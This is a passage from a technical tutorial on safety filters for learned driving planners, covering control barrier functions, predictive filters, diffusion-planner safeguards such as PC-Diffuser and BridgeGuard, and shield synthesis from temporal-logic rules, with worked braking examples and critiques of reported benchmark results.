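| 50 m | 20 m/s | 14 m | 3.89 m/s² |
| 38 m | 20 m/s | 2 m | 0.56 m/s² |
| 36 m | 20 m/s | 0 m | 0 m/s² |
| 38 m | 16 m/s | 2 m | −1.67 m/s² |
| 36 m | 12 m/s | 0 m | −4.44 m/s² |

At 50 m, the acceleration cap is above the follower's maximum of 2 m/s², so the filter has no effect. At 38 m, the filter reduces a proposed acceleration of 2 m/s² to 0.56 m/s² but leaves a proposed 0.3 m/s² unchanged.

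The last row is a problem because it can leave the quadratic program without a solution. Suppose a car travelling at 12 m/s pulls into the lane 36 m ahead. The filter then requires braking at 4.44 m/s², but the follower's assured braking is only 4 m/s². If the other car holds its speed, full braking keeps the headway within a few centimetres of what the rule requires. If it brakes to a stop at 8 m/s², the follower hits it at about 6 m/s (23 km/h).

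The same thing can happen without a car cutting in. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, 36 m apart, when the leader brakes at 8 m/s². The filter brakes gently at first, because the speeds are still similar, and then harder. After 1.25 s it requires more than 4 m/s². If the brakes deliver exactly 4 m/s² from then on, the follower stops about 0.2 m short of the leader, and even a short lag in the brakes would eliminate that gap.

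So with these brakes, *h* is not a control barrier function, because the definition requires a command within the car's limits at every state in the set, and some states have none. Papers often call a function a barrier function before anyone has shown that such a command always exists, so a builder should look for that part of the proof. Ames and colleagues ran into a milder form of the problem. Their first simulated car always kept its headway, but it braked and accelerated harder than comfort limits allow because they had put no limit on the wheel force.

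### Putting the brakes into the barrier

The headway rule fails because it ignores stopping distances. A better function for the two cars subtracts the follower's stopping distance and adds the leader's:

*h* = *D* + *u*²/(2*B*) − *v*²/(2*b*),

where *b* is the follower's assured braking (4 m/s²) and *B* the leader's hardest (8 m/s²). If the leader brakes as hard as it can, d*h*/d*t* works out as −*v*(1 + *a*/*b*), and the barrier condition becomes

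*a* ≤ *b*(γ*h*/*v* − 1).

At *h* = 0 this requires braking at exactly *b*, which the follower can always do. Ames and colleagues made the same kind of repair by deriving the largest set of states from which the car can keep its headway with limited braking, along with a simpler, more conservative set. Their lane-keeping barrier is the distance left before the car is 0.9 m off centre minus the distance it needs to stop drifting.

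The required gap still depends on the decay rate γ. To hold 20 m/s, the follower needs 25 m plus *v*/γ. With γ = 2 that is 35 m, the same as Prebet and colleagues' condition gave for a half-second cycle, because 1/γ takes the place of the cycle time. With γ = 0.5 it is 65 m. A low rate makes the car slow early and smoothly but keeps it far back in traffic. A high rate lets it follow more closely, but the theory assumes that the filter acts continuously. A layer that updates every half-second could not safely use a rate above 2 here, and it would need extra margin for any brake delay.

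Another difficulty is that the barrier condition places no limit on the follower's acceleration if *h* depends only on position. For example, if the only requirement is that the cars do not touch, then *h* = *D* and d*h*/d*t* = *u* − *v*, which does not contain the acceleration. Higher-order barrier functions solve this by differentiating again. They define a second function, ψ = d*h*/d*t* + *kh*, and apply the barrier condition to ψ. *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree* (2019) shows that the car then stays in the set where both *h* and ψ are at least zero.

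This brings the acceleration back into the condition, but the condition can still require more braking than the car has. For the two cars, ψ = *u* − *v* + *kD*. If ψ is zero when the leader is braking at 8 m/s², the follower has to brake harder than that. Ames and colleagues warned that their construction for such cases may fail when commands have limits, and in 2016 they called the design of barrier functions under those conditions an open question. *Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems* (2020) addresses limits that change over time, again with cruise control as the example.

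### Backup controllers and predictive filters

For the two cars, a stopping-distance formula is enough to build a valid barrier function. With steering, curved roads and tyre forces, there is usually no such formula. Backup barrier functions instead rely on simulating the fallback, called the backup controller, from the current state in every cycle, as some of the recoverability checks described earlier do. The backup controller must respect the car's limits. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) defines the implicit safe set as the states from which this simulated run stays safe and reaches a backup set, such as standstill, within a fixed time.

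This set always has an admissible command, because the backup controller supplies one. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025) proves this and uses it to guarantee recursive feasibility. The learned planner still proposes each command. The filter calculates how the simulated run would change with that command and makes the smallest correction that keeps the run safe. The braking barrier for the two cars is a case where the simulation has an exact formula.

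The simulated run consists of separate points, so the car could in principle leave the safe set between them. Hobbs and colleagues describe how to tighten the constraints at those points enough to cover the whole run. According to *Braking within Barriers* (2025), it is harder to find a backup controller and a backup set that satisfy all the conditions together.

A predictive safety filter does not fix the backup manoeuvre in advance. In each cycle it searches for a sequence of commands that

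- starts with a command as close as possible to the learned planner's;
- keeps the predicted state within the constraints at every step;
- ends in a terminal set, where a known controller can keep the car safe from then on.

The filter passes the planner's command unchanged if a sequence exists that starts with exactly that command. The search can fail in one cycle after succeeding in the previous one. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) handles this by shortening the horizon and following the rest of the last successful sequence, much as a layer with a stored fail-safe trajectory would. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) reports that such a filter kept a vehicle safe under any unsafe control signal.

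The filter depends on its model of the system, and Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, point out that even minor deviations from the model can leave the filter without a solution. They add a second optimisation problem that always has a solution, because it permits constraint violations but penalises them. Its solutions bring the system back towards states where the original filter works. This mechanism cannot guarantee safety during the recovery, but it is better than having the solver fail while the vehicle is moving. They tested it on numerical examples.

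### What a learned barrier function gives up

At a busy junction, nobody can write down a good *h* by hand, so some teams train a neural network to represent it. The network may cover far more complicated scenes, but the forward-invariance proof requires the barrier condition to hold at every state in the set, and training only encourages the network to satisfy it at the states in the training data. Nath and colleagues' neural barrier function failed for this reason, keeping only 46.4% of runs safe.

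A good fit is not enough either, because the filter uses the slope of *h* as well as its value. Two functions can agree to within a few centimetres everywhere and still have such different slopes that the filter would choose different commands. To restore the proof, engineers have to verify the trained function over the whole set, which is practical only for small networks, or accept a probabilistic claim.

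### Constraints inside the denoising process

Several recent filters apply to diffusion planners. A diffusion planner starts with a trajectory of random noise and removes a little of the noise at each of several steps until a plausible plan remains. It therefore involves two kinds of time, the denoising steps in the computation and the seconds of driving that the plan describes.

*SafeDiffuser* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applies the barrier condition over the denoising steps. It treats each point of the trajectory as if it could move freely from one denoising step to the next. A quadratic program then changes the point's movement as little as possible while pushing it out of any forbidden region. The initial noise almost always violates the constraints, so the method requires only that every point be outside the forbidden regions by the end of denoising.

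During denoising, a point in the planned path can get stuck on the wrong side of an obstacle. Xiao and colleagues therefore offer two variants, one that relaxes the constraint early and one that tightens it gradually. In their maze tests, ordinary diffusion plans went deep into the forbidden areas, while the filtered plans stayed out of them to within rounding error. Filtering increased the time per denoising step from 0.007 s to about 0.11 s. At that rate, the 256 steps used for the maze would take almost half a minute.

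Such a plan can satisfy the constraints at every point and still be impossible to drive. Two consecutive points may lie on opposite sides of an obstacle, or be too far apart for a car to cover the distance in time. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge a gap between planning and control, and leave safety between the points to a lower-level controller. They tested their method on mazes, simulated walking robots and a robot arm, but not on cars. *D-SafeMPC* (Sayar, Daş and colleagues, 2026) addresses the gap for a robot arm by having a model-based controller refine the trajectory at each denoising step.

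### PC-Diffuser

*PC-Diffuser* (Ku and Lyu, 2026) applies the barrier condition over seconds of driving. It filters DiffusionPlanner, a network that predicts the trajectories of the car and its neighbours together.

The filter's barrier function treats each vehicle as a capsule around a line segment from the middle of its rear end to the middle of its front end. Its value is the shortest distance between two such segments, minus a safety margin that allows for the vehicles' widths. Many filters instead use the distance between the vehicles' centres, which is too cautious on a road. For two cars 4.8 m long and 1.9 m wide, circles large enough to cover them overlap whenever the centres are less than about 5.2 m apart, so cars side by side in neighbouring 3.5 m lanes would count as colliding. With capsules, they need only 1.9 m between their centre lines.

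At each denoising step, the method does the following:

1. It takes the network's current estimate of the finished plan.
2. It flags every neighbour whose predicted path comes close to this plan. A flagged neighbour stays flagged for the remaining steps.
3. It simulates a car following the plan. A tracking controller chooses the steering and speed. The filter keeps the steering and changes the speed as little as possible, so that the barrier condition holds for each flagged neighbour.
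4. It puts the corrected trajectory back into the diffusion process with the appropriate amount of noise, so that the network can adjust the rest of the plan to the correction.

The steering stays as planned, so the car follows the network's path and changes only its speed. After the last denoising step, the car executes the first action and then plans again.

Ku and Lyu ran their main test on all 68 scenarios in nuPlan's Val14 set in which DiffusionPlanner had collided. They used nuPlan's composite score, which ranges from 0 to 1.

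| Method | Collision rate | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionPlanner alone | 100% | 0.00 |
| Guidance by a distance penalty | 74.29% | 0.15 |
| SafeDiffuser, basic | 81.43% | 0.10 |
| SafeDiffuser, relaxed | 78.57% | 0.15 |
| SafeDiffuser, gradually tightened | 88.57% | 0.07 |
| Predictive control with barrier constraints | 79.29% | 0.10 |
| PC-Diffuser | 10.29% | 0.59 |

The original planner's collision rate is 100% because the scenarios were chosen from its failures, and almost any change to the planner will tend to lower the rate on such a set. The other methods also changed the planner and still collided in 74–89% of cases, which shows roughly how large this effect could be. PC-Diffuser's advantage is far too big to explain that way. The percentages don't all seem to come from the same number of scenarios, because PC-Diffuser's 10.29% is seven out of 68 while the other methods' figures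 fit a set of 70, but a difference of two scenarios would matter little. Some of the paper's other rates correspond to half a collision, so the rate may be an average of nuPlan's collision score, which can take the value 0.5.

The composite score rose from 0.83 to 0.88 on the full Val14 set. On Test14-hard, a set of 280 difficult scenarios, it rose from 0.69 to 0.78. The former collision cases make up about 7% of Val14, and raising their score from zero to 0.59 would add about 0.04 to the average. Most of the gain on Val14 therefore comes from these cases, and the filter seems to have done little harm elsewhere. It could still have caused a few new collisions that are not visible in the composite score.

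Ku and Lyu also removed one component at a time. When the simulated car no longer had to follow a model of vehicle motion, the collision rate rose to 21.32%. When they flagged every neighbour as a risk, the collision rate was 11.76%, which is one more scenario with a collision than under the full method. The score, however, dropped to 0.47 because the car became too cautious.

Filtering only the finished plan gave a collision rate of 16.91% and took 1.5 times as long as running the planner unfiltered. Filtering at every denoising step took five times as long as the unfiltered planner and produced only two plans a second, so a car travelling at 20 m/s would cover 10 m between plans. A builder could reasonably choose to filter only the finished plan, which gives most of the benefit and responds much sooner.

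### Is standing still always an option?

Ku and Lyu prove a feasibility theorem that some speed always satisfies the barrier condition. With the steering held fixed, they write d*h*/d*t* = *cv*, where *v* is the car's speed and *c* depends on its position, heading and steering. If *c* is zero or positive, any forward speed satisfies the condition. If *c* is negative, *v* = 0 makes d*h*/d*t* zero, which satisfies the condition whenever *h* is at least zero. The proof is correct for this model, but two of its assumptions do not hold on a real road.

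One assumption is that the car can change speed instantly. The filter converts its chosen speed into an acceleration by dividing the change in speed by the time step, and the published code does not limit the result. For a car travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary vehicle 40 m ahead, with a decay rate of 0.5, the permitted speed is 0.5 × 40 = 20 m/s, so the filter has not yet intervened. From then on, the speed must fall in proportion to the distance, which initially requires braking at 10 m/s². With assured braking of 4 m/s², the car needs 50 m to stop, so it hits the vehicle at about 9 m/s even if it brakes as hard as it can from the moment the filter intervenes.

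The headway rule has the same fault. A limit on acceleration would make the filter reflect what the car can do, but the theorem would no longer hold. For the theorem to hold with that limit, the barrier would have to include the stopping distance.

The proof also treats the neighbours as stationary within each step. Their motion should add a term *m*, so that d*h*/d*t* = *cv* + *m*. If the car stands still while an oncoming vehicle 6 m away approaches at 5 m/s, d*h*/d*t* is −5. With a decay rate of 0.5, the condition requires at least −3, so standing still is not admissible. The method moves the neighbours along their predicted paths from one step to the next, so it accounts for the shorter distance only afterwards. When the neighbour is moving away, the omission makes the filter too cautious. For example, if two cars are driving at 20 m/s, 36 m apart, the filter would slow the follower to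 18 m/s.

PC-Diffuser predicts the paths of neighbouring vehicles with the same network that proposes the plan. It uses one forecast per neighbour, whereas reachability analysis would cover every movement within the assumed limits. If a driver departs from the forecast, the guarantee does not apply.

A smaller gap is that the barrier is smooth only when the two segments have a single pair of closest points. Parallel segments lying side by side have many such pairs. Ku and Lyu treat this as an exception, although it happens whenever two cars drive alongside each other. The practical effect is probably slight, because speed hardly affects the distance between parallel cars.

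The experiments suggest that the condition could not always be met. Ku and Lyu measured how often their quadratic program used slack variables, which let a solver violate a constraint but penalize the violation. A program that always has a solution would not need them. The theorem covers only states where *h* is at least zero, so the slack may come from trajectories that had already entered the safety margin.

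These gaps may help explain why about seven collisions remain. Ku and Lyu attribute them to the simulator, where other cars sometimes close in on the automated car from all sides and leave it no room to escape. That is plausible, since Le Large and colleagues also judged most of their remaining nuPlan collisions to be artefacts. But Ku and Lyu do not sort the collisions by cause, and the total alone cannot show whether a collision came from the simulator, a wrong forecast, late braking or a situation that needed a swerve. A builder would need to log the braking that the filter requested, the slack it used and the error in each forecast to separate these causes.

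### BridgeGuard

*BridgeGuard* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes almost the opposite correction: it changes the shape of the path and keeps the planner's target speed. It also uses a learned measure of danger instead of calculating one from the positions of other vehicles. A network called DistanceFieldNet uses the planner's internal bird's-eye view of the scene to estimate how far inside an obstacle a given point lies at a given moment in the next half-second. At each denoising step, the method fits a smooth curve with three coefficients to the path and adjusts the coefficients to reduce this estimate.

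DistanceFieldNet is trained in a way that addresses the weaknesses of learned barrier functions. It learns the slope of the distance as well as its value. It also trains on points from a range of typical manoeuvres, many of them inside obstacles, because recordings of good driving contain few dangerous positions.

Qiu and colleagues prove that the final trajectory is safe with probability one, but only for an idealised process that runs in continuous time with an exact distance function. They state that the proof does not extend to the actual system, which uses a learned distance function and a finite number of corrections. BridgeGuard should therefore count as an empirical method.

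They tested it on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator, with two diffusion planners whose weights they left unchanged.

| Planner | Driving score | Routes completed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive (geometric version) | 80.79 → 90.46 | 58.18% → 74.09% |
| BridgeDrive | 87.99 → 90.88 | 74.99% → 76.36% |

The improvement amounts to about 35 routes for DiffusionDrive, which is hard to dismiss, but only about three for BridgeDrive. In a separate comparison of training methods, Qiu and colleagues report an average success rate of 75.23%, give or take about one percentage point, with the same number and source of training points. This rate is barely distinguishable from that of BridgeDrive alone, although the driving score improved by about three points.

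The design would do little for the two cars in one lane. The method examines only the next half second of the path, in which the follower travels 10 m, so it misses a stationary leader 30 m ahead, although the follower needs 50 m to stop. Even when the method detects the leader, it can only steer the follower around it, because it does not change the target speed. The correction also does not depend on how fast the car is approaching an obstacle, because the distance is zero everywhere outside the obstacle. Qiu and colleagues list as a limitation that the slope can become very small deep inside an obstacle, which weakens the correction where the path is worst.

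Empirical improvements like these don't require barrier functions. *DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026), which also starts from DiffusionDrive, adds penalties for unsafe trajectories during training. At run time, it scores slightly altered versions of each plan and chooses the safest. On NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded driving, the number of scenes scoring zero (for a collision, leaving the road or driving in the wrong direction) fell from 653 to 340 out of 12,146.

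## Building a shield from temporal-logic rules for reinforcement learning

A control barrier function needs a smooth formula for the safety margin, and many traffic rules can't be written that way. For example, "signal before you change lane" is about the order of events. A shield is a checker that software computes from such rules and a model of the traffic situation. It suits planners trained by reinforcement learning that pick from a short list of actions, such as accelerate, hold speed, brake or change lane. Before the car drives, the software works through every possible course of events in the model and stores the permitted actions for each situation, so the shield only has to look up the current situation at run time.

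### Two driving rules written as formulas

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes a sequence of time steps. In each step, simple statements such as "the car is signalling" are either true or false. Besides "and", "or" and "not", the logic has four operators:

- **X** *p*: *p* is true in the next step.
- **G** *p*: *p* is true in this step and every later one.
- **F** *p*: *p* is true in this step or some later one.
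- *p* **U** *q*: *q* becomes true at some point, and *p* is true in every step before that.

With ¬ for "not" and → for "if … then", two driving rules look like this:

- Keep at least one cell of road between the cars: **G**(gap ≥ 1).
- Signal before changing lane: **G**(¬signal → **X** ¬change).

The second formula means that if the car isn't signalling in some step, it does not change lane in the next.

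Both are safety rules, because any violation happens after a finite number of steps and nothing later can undo it. "A waiting car eventually moves off", **G**(wait → **F** go), is not a safety rule, because however long the car has waited, it might still go. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) builds shields for safety rules only, so the incentive to drive at all has to come from the reward.

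### From rules to permitted actions

Alshiekh and colleagues' construction has five steps.

1. *Turn the rules into an automaton.* An automaton is a simple machine that moves between a fixed number of states as events happen. For the signalling rule, it only has to remember whether the car signalled in the last step, so it needs two ordinary states and an error state. It enters the error state, and stays there, if the car changes lane without having signalled.
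2. *Model the traffic.* A second automaton describes in coarse terms how the traffic can develop after each action. It must be conservative, so anything that real traffic can do has to be possible in the model.
3. *Combine the two.* Each state of the combined system pairs a state of the rule automaton with a state of the traffic model. This gives a two-player safety game. In each step, the environment chooses what the car observes and the car chooses an action. The car loses if it ever breaks a rule.
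4. *Find the winning region.* This is the set of states from which the car can obey the rules forever, whatever the environment does. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual backward search. It starts with the states that break a rule, adds every state from which the environment can force the car into one of them, and repeats this until there is nothing left to add.
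5. *List the permitted actions.* An action is permitted if it leads to a state in the winning region.

The winning region is an invariant set found by exhaustive search, and the safety proof is the same induction as before. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield is as permissive as the traffic model allows, meaning that it blocks an action only if that action could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the model.

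If the traffic does something that the model rules out, Alshiekh and colleagues count the game as won by the car, because the shield only has to work where the model is right. Every action is permitted once the car has won, so on a real road the shield stops restricting the planner just when the traffic has departed from the model. A builder should detect such departures and start the fallback.

### Twelve states by hand

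A very coarse model of the two cars in one lane is small enough to solve by hand. The leader's speed is constant. The gap is 1 to 4 cells, and the follower closes it by 0, 1 or 2 cells per step. Before each move, the follower can brake (lower the closing speed by one), hold, or accelerate (raise it by one), as long as the closing speed stays between 0 and 2. The gap must never fall below 1.

The state with gap 1 and closing speed 2 is lost, even though the follower has not yet broken the rule, because the follower can only slow to closing speed 1, which takes the gap to 0. The next round of the search looks for states in which every action leads to a violation or to this lost state. It finds none, so the search ends with eleven winning states. One of these is gap 2 with closing speed 2, where the follower can brake twice to reach gap 1 with closing speed 0 and stay there.

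The permitted actions are:

| Gap | Closing speed 0 | Closing speed 1 | Closing speed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hold | brake | *lost* |
| 2 | hold, accelerate | brake, hold | brake |
| 3 | hold, accelerate | brake, hold | brake |
| 4 | hold, accelerate | brake, hold, accelerate | brake, hold |

All but two of the blocked actions would break the rule at once. At gap 3 and closing speed 1, accelerating raises the closing speed to 2 and reduces the gap to 1. The rule still holds, but the follower is in the lost state, where any next move will break the rule. Holding speed at gap 3 and closing speed 2 leads to the same state. A checker that tested only the next step would allow both actions.

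### A leader that can brake

With a constant leader, this is a search problem. A state is winning if some sequence of the follower's actions avoids a violation. If the leader can brake, a sequence that works against one leader may fail against another, and the follower can't tell in advance how the leader will behave. It needs an action that works whatever the leader does next, then another that works whatever the leader does after that, and so on. This makes the problem a game, like chess, with the leader treated as a hostile player. Other drivers don't want a crash, but a strategy that works against a hostile leader also works with an ordinary one. Könighofer and colleagues add that a worst-case model is useful when there isn't enough data to estimate probabilities.

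If the leader can brake once, at any time, and doing so adds one to the closing speed, the model must also record whether the leader has braked. This doubles the number of states from 12 to 24. Before the leader brakes, four combinations are lost: gap 1 with closing speed 1, and gaps 1, 2 and 3 with closing speed 2. For instance, if both cars brake at gap 3 and closing speed 2, the closing speed stays at 2 and the gap falls to 1.

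If the leader can brake in every step, it can cancel out all the follower's braking. The shield then can't guarantee safety from any state with a closing speed above 0, however large the gap, and a follower with closing speed 0 has to brake in every step to be sure that it doesn't rise. A real leader can't keep braking because it eventually stops, but the model leaves this out because it contains only the difference between the two speeds. The model is conservative, so the shield is sound but too restrictive for driving. Adding the leader's own speed to the model fixes this but multiplies the number of states again.

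### Synthesised shields and hand-written rules

Alshiekh and colleagues tested a shield on a simulated car that learned to drive around a block in an area of 480 by 480 pixels. The car moved 3 pixels per step and could turn by at most 7.5 degrees. The shield received only information about which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall, and the software computed the shield in two seconds. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded car, which was still crashing at the end of training. Nothing else moved in the simulation, so these results are weak evidence of how a shield would perform in traffic.

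*Shield Synthesis for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Lorber and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes shields built from linear temporal logic, from probabilistic temporal logic and from timed automata, which can express limits in continuous time. *It's Time to Play Safe* (Bloem and colleagues, 2020) uses timed shields on a platoon of cars while the controller learns and afterwards. *Shield Synthesis for Real* (2019) includes a case study of an autonomous driving system.

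Two recent highway studies report more figures, but neither solves a game. *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, by Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues at the University of Bergamo, addresses the same 2025 challenge problem that Prebet and colleagues worked on. The Bergamo team wrote the rules by hand, for example "if the gap is no more than the RSS distance, slow down", and a separate program applied them to each decision of the neural network. The challenge supplied two kinds of network. Training rewarded the base network for speed and penalised it for collisions, but rewarded the adversarial network for causing collisions. Each run lasted up to 100 simulated seconds.

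| Network and road | Crashes without rules | Crashes with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Base, one lane | 0 of 100 runs | 0 of 300 |
| Base, three lanes | 10 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Adversarial, one lane | 100 of 100 | 0 of 300 |
| Adversarial, three lanes | 100 of 100 | 1 of 100 |

The networks crashed 210 times in total without the rules and once with them. However, 200 of the 210 crashes came from networks trained to crash. Including these networks makes a good stress test, since a safety layer should work with any planner, but it exaggerates the benefit for an ordinary one. The fairest comparison is the base network on three lanes, which crashed ten times without the rules and never with them.

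The rules changed between 15% and 63% of decisions, depending on the network and the set of rules. Some of these changes were unrelated to safety, because one rule required the car to speed up when the road ahead was clear. With this rule, the base network covered 1.44 km on one lane instead of 0.97 km. The strictest set of rules always kept the distance that a car at top speed would need behind a stationary vehicle, and with it the base network covered only 80 m. The network tended to slow to a stop when it detected no car ahead, and the strict rules made this happen sooner. The average overhead was at most about 6 s per run, or roughly 30 ms per decision.

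Bombarda and colleagues first tried to prove LTL properties of their rules, but the model checker could not do it, so they proved invariants instead, such as "if the gap is no more than the RSS distance, the output is *slower*". These proofs establish that the program follows its rules, but not that the rules prevent collisions. Fulton and Platzer, and Prebet and colleagues, support the stronger claim by deriving monitors from a proved model of the cars' motion.

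The single crash under the rules happened because the simulator reported only the four nearest vehicles ahead. A car in the same lane appeared in the data only after the automated car had overtaken a vehicle in another lane, and with one decision per second there was no time to react. There were no crashes at two decisions per second, including in 50 extra runs of this configuration.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses a lookup table that resembles the output of shield synthesis. Four yes-or-no tests check whether the car is at a safe distance from the vehicles ahead and behind, in its own lane and the next one. For each of the 16 combinations of results, the table lists which of four actions (faster, slower, hold, change lane) are allowed. The system has 11 small networks, each of which chooses from a different subset of the actions.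 It tries at most three networks per decision, each time using one whose subset excludes the actions already rejected. If the table allows none of the three proposed actions, the system uses the fourth.

They also use a reward machine, an automaton that determines the reward. It has four states, for keeping or changing lane at a safe or unsafe distance. The car receives more reward for going faster in the safe states and none in the unsafe ones. The reward machine therefore discourages dangerous driving but doesn't rule it out, as a shield does within the model.

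The system was tested in the CARLA simulator with ordinary traffic and with adversarial traffic, in which cars in the next lane sometimes forced their way in.

| Runs without a collision | Ordinary traffic | Adversarial traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Two lanes | 100% | 92.9% |
| Three lanes | 100% | 86.6% |
| Joining the motorway | 100% | 95.4% |
| Leaving the motorway | 100% | 92.7% |

The ordinary results are impressive, but the conditions were easy. The car's top speed was 10 m/s (36 km/h), and the simulator gave it the exact positions and speeds of other vehicles. The adversarial results are more informative, because cars commonly cut in on motorways. A synthesised shield would have to include cut-ins among the environment's moves, and the search would then show in advance which states are lost if a car cuts in. Yan and colleagues' table comes from distance formulas alone, and nobody has checked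 that an allowed action always leaves an allowed and safe action afterwards.

### Shields that accept some risk

A shield with an absolute guarantee treats a one-in-a-billion event the same as a likely one. If brakes or sensors can fail at any moment, there may be no action it can guarantee is safe. A probabilistic shield instead uses a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads to several possible next states with known probabilities. It blocks an action if the risk of a violation is too high. Könighofer and colleagues explain that shields usually calculate this risk over a limited number of steps, because even a tiny chance of a violation at each step becomes a near certainty over an endless drive.

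They give an example in which action *A* is safe, action *B* leads to a bad state 10% of the time, and the total risk over four steps must not exceed 10%. Taking *B* now and *A* from then on carries a total risk of 10%, which is within the limit, so a shield that looks only at the current state will allow *B* at every step. A planner that takes *B* all four times has a total risk of 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. To enforce the limit, the shield has to track what the planner has already done.

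Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that the usual probabilistic shields, called δ-shields, compare the risk of each action with the lowest risk possible from the current state but don't limit the total risk. A probabilistic shield may therefore have a threshold without limiting how often the car crashes.

Even with memory, a probabilistic shield can't offer everything that an absolute shield does. Heck and colleagues prove that no probabilistic shield can both keep every planner within the risk limit and leave every safe planner alone. In a driving version of their argument, half of all trips lead to junction 1 and half to junction 2, and the limit is a 1% chance of a crash per trip. At either junction, the car can wait safely or pull out into a gap, which ends in a crash 2% of the time. A planner that pulls out at only one of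 the junctions has a 1% risk per trip, which is acceptable, but one that pulls out at both has a 2% risk. When a car pulls out at junction 1, the shield has no information about what the planner would have done at junction 2. Allowing the manoeuvre at both junctions therefore lets the 2% planner through, while blocking it at either one interferes with a planner that was within the limit.

Builders therefore have to compromise on the safety guarantee, the actions permitted, or the memory required. Heck and colleagues' pessimistic shield assumes the worst about everything it can't observe. It keeps to the limit, but in their experiments it permitted no more actions than an absolute shield. Their optimistic shield assumes the best and blocks only a few clearly dangerous actions, so its guarantee is much weaker. A third design keeps to the limit and gradually permits more actions as the system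 runs, but it may need a very large record of past situations and actions.

The time span a risk limit covers also matters. Suppose a shield allows a one-in-a-million risk of a crash with each decision, and the car makes ten decisions a second. If the planner uses the whole allowance every time, the risk of a crash is about 3.5% per hour.

### Too many states, or cells that are too big

Even a water tank with one valve produces a game with 602 states in Alshiekh and colleagues' example. For the two cars in one lane, a gap of up to 100 m in 1 m cells and two speeds of up to 40 m/s in 1 m/s cells give 160,000 states. Each further car adds a position and a speed, which multiplies the number of states by 4,000, so three cars need 640 million states and four need about 2.6 trillion. Könighofer and colleagues say that current methods can handle billions of states and that real applications may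 need far more. Leaving out anything that does not affect safety, such as the destination, reduces the number of states, but the other vehicles on a busy road can't be left out.

Larger cells reduce the number of states, but they make the shield more cautious. Suppose the cells are 10 m long, a step lasts half a second, and the follower is closing in at 3 m/s. The gap shrinks by 1.5 m per step, so it usually stays in the same cell and occasionally drops to the next. The model has to allow both outcomes, but in the game the environment can choose the drop every time. The modelled gap can then shrink by 10 m every half-second, as if the follower were closing in at 20 m/s. Removing the drop from the model because it is rare would make the shield more permissive but no longer safe.

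*Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) traces much of this excess caution to grids that do not fit the way the system moves. In extreme cases, no grid works until the variables are changed, after which a simple one is enough. For the two cars, the stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, so the boundary of the winning region curves across the cells. If one axis is the gap that would remain after both cars brake to a stop, the boundary is a straight line and can follow the cell edges. The paper proves that the shield's guarantee also holds for the original system.

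Lanes are also a kind of grid, and a car changing lanes is in two of them at once, so both highway studies treat it as occupying both. Yan and colleagues' results suggest that this has a large effect. In adversarial two-lane traffic, an earlier method that checks each action against safe distances avoided a collision in only 38.0% of runs. The same method reached 87.5% with their revised way of assigning vehicles to lanes and some related changes. Their complete system added only about five percentage points.

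### Rules that conflict

Suppose we add a rule against dawdling to the twelve-state example, requiring the follower to close the gap by at least one cell in every step. The gap is used up after at most three steps, so every state is losing, the winning region is empty, and no shield can be built. Könighofer and colleagues advise relaxing the requirements in such cases, if possible. It is much better to find the conflict while building the shield than on the road, where a similar conflict arose in SanDRA between keeping a distance and not braking abruptly. But the empty region does not show which rule to relax, so engineers still have to rank the rules.

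Hand-written rules need the same ranking, and nothing forces the person writing them to examine its consequences. In Bombarda and colleagues' rules, "slow down if too close" and "move right if the right-hand lane is free" could apply at once, and moving right took priority. A car too close to the one ahead therefore changes lane instead of braking whenever the right-hand lane counts as free. The test for a free lane covers only vehicles ahead, so a car coming up from behind in that lane would not stop the manoeuvre.

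Yan and colleagues' table forbids slowing down when the car behind is too close, and forbids holding speed or accelerating when the car ahead is too close. If both are too close and the next lane is blocked, these rules leave no permitted action, and the table lists holding speed as the safe action. Under RSS, the car would have to brake, because the car behind is responsible for its own distance. Holding speed when the car ahead is already too close leads to a collision if that car brakes hard.

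## Correcting a rejected plan by replacement, projection or masking

When the checker rejects a proposal, the car still needs a command for that cycle. It can execute a stored manoeuvre, as in online verification, or the nearest command that passes the check, as with a barrier function. A shield can prevent the rejection by offering the planner only permitted actions. Krasowski and colleagues call these corrections replacement, projection and masking, respectively. They place different requirements on the checker and make the car drive differently even when the set of safe actions is the same.

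### The three operations

As before, φ(*s*, *a*) is 1 if the checker has verified action *a* in state *s*, and *A*<sub>φ</sub>(*s*) is the set of all verified actions. Replacement executes

*a*<sub>exec</sub> = *a* if φ(*s*, *a*) = 1, and ψ(*s*) otherwise,

where ψ(*s*) is a verified action that depends on the state but not on the proposal. It is usually the fallback. It can also be a random draw from *A*<sub>φ</sub>(*s*), which helps a planner to explore during training but would make for an odd ride. The checker has to supply only one safe action. The drawback, according to Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis*, is that the replacement may differ so much from the proposal that the vehicle can't complete its task.

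Projection executes the verified action closest to the proposal:

*a*<sub>exec</sub> = the *â* that minimises dist(*a*, *â*) subject to φ(*s*, *â*) = 1.

Projection requires a checker that describes the safe actions with inequalities, as a barrier function does, rather than one that only answers yes or no. A solver needs this description to search for the safe action closest to the rejected one. Designers must also choose how to measure distance between actions, for instance by deciding how many degrees of steering count as much as 1 m/s² of braking. For a list of manoeuvres there may be no sensible distance, since neither "brake" nor "change right" is obviously closer to "change left".

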